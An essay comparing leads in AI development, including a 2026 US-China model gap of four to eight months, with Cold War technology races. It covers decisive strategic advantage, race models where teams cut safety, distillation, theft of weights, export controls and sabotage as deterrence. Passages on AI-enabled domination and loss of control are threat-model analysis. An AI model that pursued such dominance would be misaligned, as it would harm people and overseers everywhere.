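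The historical claim is hard to test because no country has been 30 years ahead in everything at once. The United States was 34 years ahead of any other country in stealth combat aircraft, but that was only one technology. One reader objected that the German army of 1939 would soon have run out of fuel in 1910 because the world's industry could not have supplied it. Kokotajlo also described a lead that had shrunk to six months as equivalent to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years. Six months would match his 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

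He found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. In his model, a project makes discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use, and may keep its own discoveries secret. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time stays the same. He compared this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as the distance between them grows.

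Then he supposed that the leader makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public research. This research pushes both sides forward, like a strong wind behind both cars, so the leader still gains a little distance but its lead in time shrinks sharply. He reckoned that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. He told a commenter that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion".

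Kokotajlo still believed that a short lead would be enough if progress was fast, and that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a sufficient lead.

The correction also changes Bostrom's example. In the nine months before the crossover, people still do most of the work. Katja Grace pointed out in her reading group that if most of the improvement during this period comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world must be improving about as fast. So the lead at the crossover, rather than at the start, has to exceed the final phase. If shared progress tripled everyone's pace during those nine months, the six-month lead would shrink to two months, and the leader would no longer finish before the follower's crossover. After the crossover, most of the acceleration comes from each project's own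 AI, as with the two cars, and the remaining lead should hold unless secrets get out.

Theft could be a bigger problem for the leader in AI than it was with the bomb. The Soviet Union had the American bomb design in 1945 but had to wait four years for plutonium. A finished AI is a set of computer files, and a thief with enough suitable computers could run it almost at once. Bostrom notes that such a system might be easy to steal. He also thinks a rival able to watch the leader closely might need many months to switch to a better approach. That seems true of a rival that learns only the method, but much less so of one that gets the files.

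### How much better a small group would have to be

Christiano doubts that even a substantial lead would let a small group dominate. In a guest contribution to Grace's reading group, he argued that new technologies usually spread across the world, or at least across one country or alliance in wartime. The inventors are outnumbered, so they soon fall behind unless their technology is good enough to compensate. They also have a reason to sell it, because a technology is more useful when more people use it.

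He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. World output was then about $80 trillion a year, so a jump of that size would have given the team the equivalent of $10 trillion, or about an eighth of the total. He added that with a 1,000-fold jump, the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

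A 10,000-fold advantage is a little over 13 doublings. If productivity rises in step with capability, a six-month lead gives that advantage only if capability doubles about every two weeks. A bigger project needs a smaller advantage. With $100 billion a year, a project would need only a 100-fold advantage to reach the same $10 trillion, and a six-month lead would provide that if capability doubled in just under a month.

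One member of the group replied that a project would not need to outproduce the world. Controlling a small but well-chosen part of the economy, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough, and a project could also come to dominate by stealing wealth faster than the world economy grew. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to get away with stealing from everyone else. He took more seriously the possibility that some resource would suddenly become far more valuable. If AI research turned out to matter more than almost anything else, a company's share of the world's resources could rise from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely, though worth considering, and agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and unexpected jump in capability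 would produce a decisive advantage.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that such jumps happen. He wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher, he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. He did that work in the 1980s and early 1990s, so his experience is much less informative about later systems than about the AI of that time.

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed more about companies than about countries. Christiano granted that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He objected to the idea that a company could gain such an advantage by keeping its inventions to itself, because it would earn less than competitors that sold theirs and so could buy fewer computers. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company that gained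 control of the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", not one that went to war with it.

### How the size of a gap affects risk-taking

A lead also affects how competitors behave, which can lengthen the lead, shorten it or end the race in disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams that each want to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the version of the model in which every team knows the others' capabilities. In that version, the risk depends on Δ, the difference in capability between the top two teams.

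In the model, each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* measures the enmity between them, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If the leader has a capability lead of Δ and chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. If the follower accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to accept defeat as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level up to Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is lower, without being overtaken.

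With complete enmity (*e* = 1), the risk of disaster is 80 per cent for a lead of 0.2 and 50 per cent for a lead of 0.5. If *e* is 0.5, the risks for the same leads fall to 60 per cent and zero. In this model a bigger lead is safer, because the leader can use it to take precautions.

More teams can also make the race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

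Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that the better-placed team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed this assumption by adding luck. In their model, the probability of winning depends on the difference in performance multiplied by *m*, which measures how decisive the race is. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the odds of winning.

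They also found that rivals who discover a wide gap between them compete less, while those who discover a narrow one cut safety drastically. On balance, making capabilities public reduces the risk unless the race is highly decisive. Intelligence about a competitor could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it reveals.

In a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A state that is behind and cannot accept losing may gamble on a technology it barely understands, while one that could live with the leader's victory has less reason to.

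There is little evidence from actual people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. The researchers' planned tests found no significant effect of either a higher maximum risk or a participant's own attitude to risk on these choices.

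In further, unplanned analyses, participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. This result is fragile because it was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each person's first choice, and it did not hold for participants who had just chosen the unsafe option themselves. A more robust finding was that people took risks after their opponent did.

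Leaders can also choose to give up a lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each race, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race when this risk is low. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, and a leader that is not too far ahead of safety research may pause until its rival catches up. Both firms then advance only as fast as safety research allows.

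In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader that slows down until its rival draws level, and then has to race anyway, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate. It would earn 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it does not slow down. But if it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level, slowing down is the better choice.

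Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and release them only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices and responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough.

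## The lead in artificial intelligence in 2026 compared with the Cold War gaps

In 2014, Bostrom gave the example of a leading AI project with a six-month head start. The lead between the two leading countries is now close to that, since the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones by most measurements from 2026. Bostrom's table of technology races lists no gaps between four months and three years.

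The measurements compare language models, nearly all of which the public can use. They don't show how far either country is from superintelligence, or whether the gap would last through a takeoff.

### Turning test scores into months

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index. A Chinese model's lag is the time between the release of the first American model that scored at least as high and its own release. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2, which scored 144.6, on 1 December 2025. OpenAI had released o4-mini, which scored 144.9, seven and a half months earlier. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

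This method gives only a rough estimate of the gap. V3.2's score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 147. A score of 147 would put the gap at about five months, and a score of 141 would put it at ten or more. A difference of a month or two between one Chinese model and the next may therefore reflect only uncertainty in the scores.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of them unpublished. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, on a scale where a 400-point gain in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model 400 points ahead would solve about 91 per cent of the tasks that its rival solves half the time. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against the best American models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found this newer Chinese model similar in ability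 to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking and other cyber tasks.

Other researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison is a rough substitute for comparing countries. Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have both made it for 2026, and The Decoder reports UK AISI's estimate.

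| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, all subjects | about 6, from release dates |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, cyber tasks | about 4, from release dates |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
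| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open-weight and closed models | 4–7, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead, which is much harder to interpret. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the performance gap fell from about 9 per cent in May to 3 per cent after a DeepSeek release in September. But Stanford's AI Index had already put it at 2.7 per cent in March. The percentage gap also shrinks when a test becomes too easy for the models. On one mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and the American GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent. On an unpublished CAISI test of translating code between programming languages, they scored 41.7 and 78 per cent.

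### What counts as catching up

As with missiles, the size of the gap depends on the milestone chosen. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large model that it planned to release with open weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of building web pages and other visible parts of software. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that Fable 5 was 37 days old and GPT-5.6 Sol only seven. If the milestone is a win in that one field, China had closed the gap.

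Kimi K3 does less well in broader comparisons. It beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose to publish. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by a Washington research group, gives Fable 5 a score of 163 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K3 158. Epoch AI found that an eight-point gap corresponded to about four months in 2026, so a five-point gap would be roughly two and a half months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, because he expected it to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks.

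Good evidence supports his suspicion about benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may train their models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished software test.

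A model can also match its rivals on tests before it is good enough to do paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs from which American companies make their money. The R-7 missile similarly made its first flight before it went on duty.

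Companies also have stronger models than they have released. A forum comment from the spring, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, puts the gap between public releases at under two months, since Moonshot's K2.6 matched a two-month-old American model on one index. But Anthropic already had its much stronger Mythos model internally in February, and the commenter thought this alone made the true gap about six months. That is one person's estimate, but the true gap must be wider than the public one if American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, though nobody outside the companies can check whether they do.

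Computing capacity gives the United States its clearest lead. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in one year than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that who owns the chips matters more than matching benchmark scores. Chips determine how many copies of a model a country can run at once and how fast it can train the next one. In Cold War terms, a benchmark score resembles a first test explosion, and computing capacity resembles the size of the stockpile. A country with one excellent model and few chips would be somewhat like the United States in 1946, which had a working bomb design but very few bombs.

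Hacking tests are the best public evidence for military use. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. Kimi K3 has therefore reached the milestone of a first success, but it is not yet a dependable weapon. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the best American models did about 20 times. The simulated network had no defenders, so none of these models has shown that it could win a real cyber conflict.

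### How the follower catches up

Published research helped followers in the Cold War, but the leader did not give away working copies of its best products. Chinese developers now do something close to this by releasing open-weight models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers who build products on these models. The nearest Cold War case is the American use of Ufimtsev's published mathematics to design stealth aircraft. Open weights also shorten the lag for other countries. Britain, France and China often needed years to follow the superpowers, but any country with enough chips can now download and run a model that is only months behind the best.

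The channel with the weakest historical precedent is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic says that four Chinese companies did this without permission, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, and it attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to them. The SCSP study gives the numbers by company:

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
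|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

These are one company's allegations about its competitors, and they cover different periods. They also count against the idea that distillation explains most of China's progress, because the two companies whose models most alarmed Americans, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are at the bottom of the list. Those two companies could have copied more without Anthropic noticing, however, or copied from other companies. SCSP also warns that the fact that the gap is shrinking does not prove that distillation is the cause.

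Still, Chinese interest in the technique is plain. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An anonymous source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) partly blames American companies' tighter defences for delays to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

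Distillation resembles the Soviet copying of IBM computers in that a developer that only imitates can't overtake the original, but distillation is much faster. The Soviet copies took seven to eight years to reach customers, whereas MiniMax reportedly directed nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Distillers can also put millions of questions to the leader's model, while the American government never gave Soviet physicists comparable access to Los Alamos.

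This dependence affects what would happen if the leader slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the homegrown capability China develops with its own chips, data and researchers from the capability it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. If American companies paused to work on safety, the homegrown part would keep improving, but Chinese developers would have no better American model to learn from. So two followers that are both seven months behind could respond very differently to a pause.

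Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way to catch up, but no weights are known to have been stolen in the public cases so far. TechSpot reported that in October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its weights. According to eSecurity Planet, researchers at a security company got into Anthropic's business systems the same month but did not reach its models. A thief would also need chips, but renting a data centre is easier than securing the uranium needed to build a bomb.

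### Export controls and the next gap

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips for roughly the same reason that Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium. Chinese companies had got around the restrictions by using American chips in data centres abroad, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of this computing. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the combined pressure from the US government and American competitors.

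Longer intervals between releases would widen the average gap even if each new model were as close to the leader at release as before. In an invented example, a company is four months behind each time it releases a model, and the leader improves steadily. If the company releases a model every six months, its lag grows from four months to ten before the next release and averages seven. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. The national gap would grow less, because several Chinese companies release models at different times. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months.

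The uranium precedent suggests some caution about how long the chip controls will work, since the Soviet Union mined its poor ore regardless of the cost. Chinese developers can also build models that need fewer chips. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and which the company says performs like models three or four times as large. Distillation could also weaken the controls, as Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes, because a developer can draw on capabilities that someone else's chips produced. The new measures are more serious than the old ones partly because they restrict both chips and distillation.

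### An attempt to hold back knowledge

In early December 2026 a dispute began over results that others could copy without chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography and had told the American government. According to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

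The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. She favoured careful disclosure, but argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The history of public-key cryptography supports her, since American academics found GCHQ's methods within a few years without any hint from Britain. A Chinese developer that is six months behind might find the same weaknesses about six months later, and unlike those academics, it already knows that they exist and are worth looking for.

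A short delay could still be useful. The Smyth Report's editors were protecting an advantage they wanted to last, whereas defenders of a cipher need only enough time to replace it. If replacing the cipher takes longer than the lead lasts, however, secrecy will end before the replacement is finished.

### What a lead of months could buy

In his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a short lead could be decisive. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and then compress decades of military progress into a few years, turning a small lead in time into an overwhelming lead in weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his conclusion that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

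The value of a lead in AI depends heavily on how much technological progress speeds up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a seven-month lead would equal just under six years of ordinary progress. That is slightly longer than the American lead in MIRVs, which brought little even in arms negotiations. For a seven-month lead to match Kokotajlo's 30 years, progress would have to be about 50 times faster than normal, and the leader would still have to keep its lead while progress accelerated.

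Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring complete domination, and question whether countries should race even if it would. Supporters of racing usually describe the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0, and if both race, each gets 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does. But suppose the danger of a catastrophe lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2 and of racing together from 2 to −1 (invented figures). Restraint is then better, whether or not the other side races. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the risks are, and nobody has measured those nearly as well as the gap between models.

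Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. States would race because they believe superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, but if they are right, the others have strong reason to go to war before it arrives.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), thought the same threat could keep the peace by deterring everyone from seeking dominance. They expected rivals to sabotage any project that came close, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking its data centres. Large data centres are much easier to find than the secret Soviet bomb plants were. But a saboteur also has to know when a project is getting close, and most American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were poor. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes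 or missiles, which makes another missile gap quite possible.

China also has a nuclear arsenal, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1945. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI would probably not free the leading country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence planned them. The Berlin study of 1961 supports his view, since even a nearly perfect attack would probably have left some Soviet weapons intact.

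Nuclear weapons protect a country less well against slower kinds of defeat than against invasion. A government might threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but the threat is hard to believe if its rival is only growing richer or quietly breaking into its computers. A leader in AI might therefore gain a great deal without attacking the follower's missiles, but it would still fall short of Bostrom's complete world domination as long as those missiles worked.

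Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: the rival might win, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI itself. Truman would have been familiar with the first two. A state that lost control of its AI would gain nothing from having finished first, so the leader has a reason to use some of its lead to work on safety. No Cold War government had this reason in the same form, because a bomb has no aims of its own.
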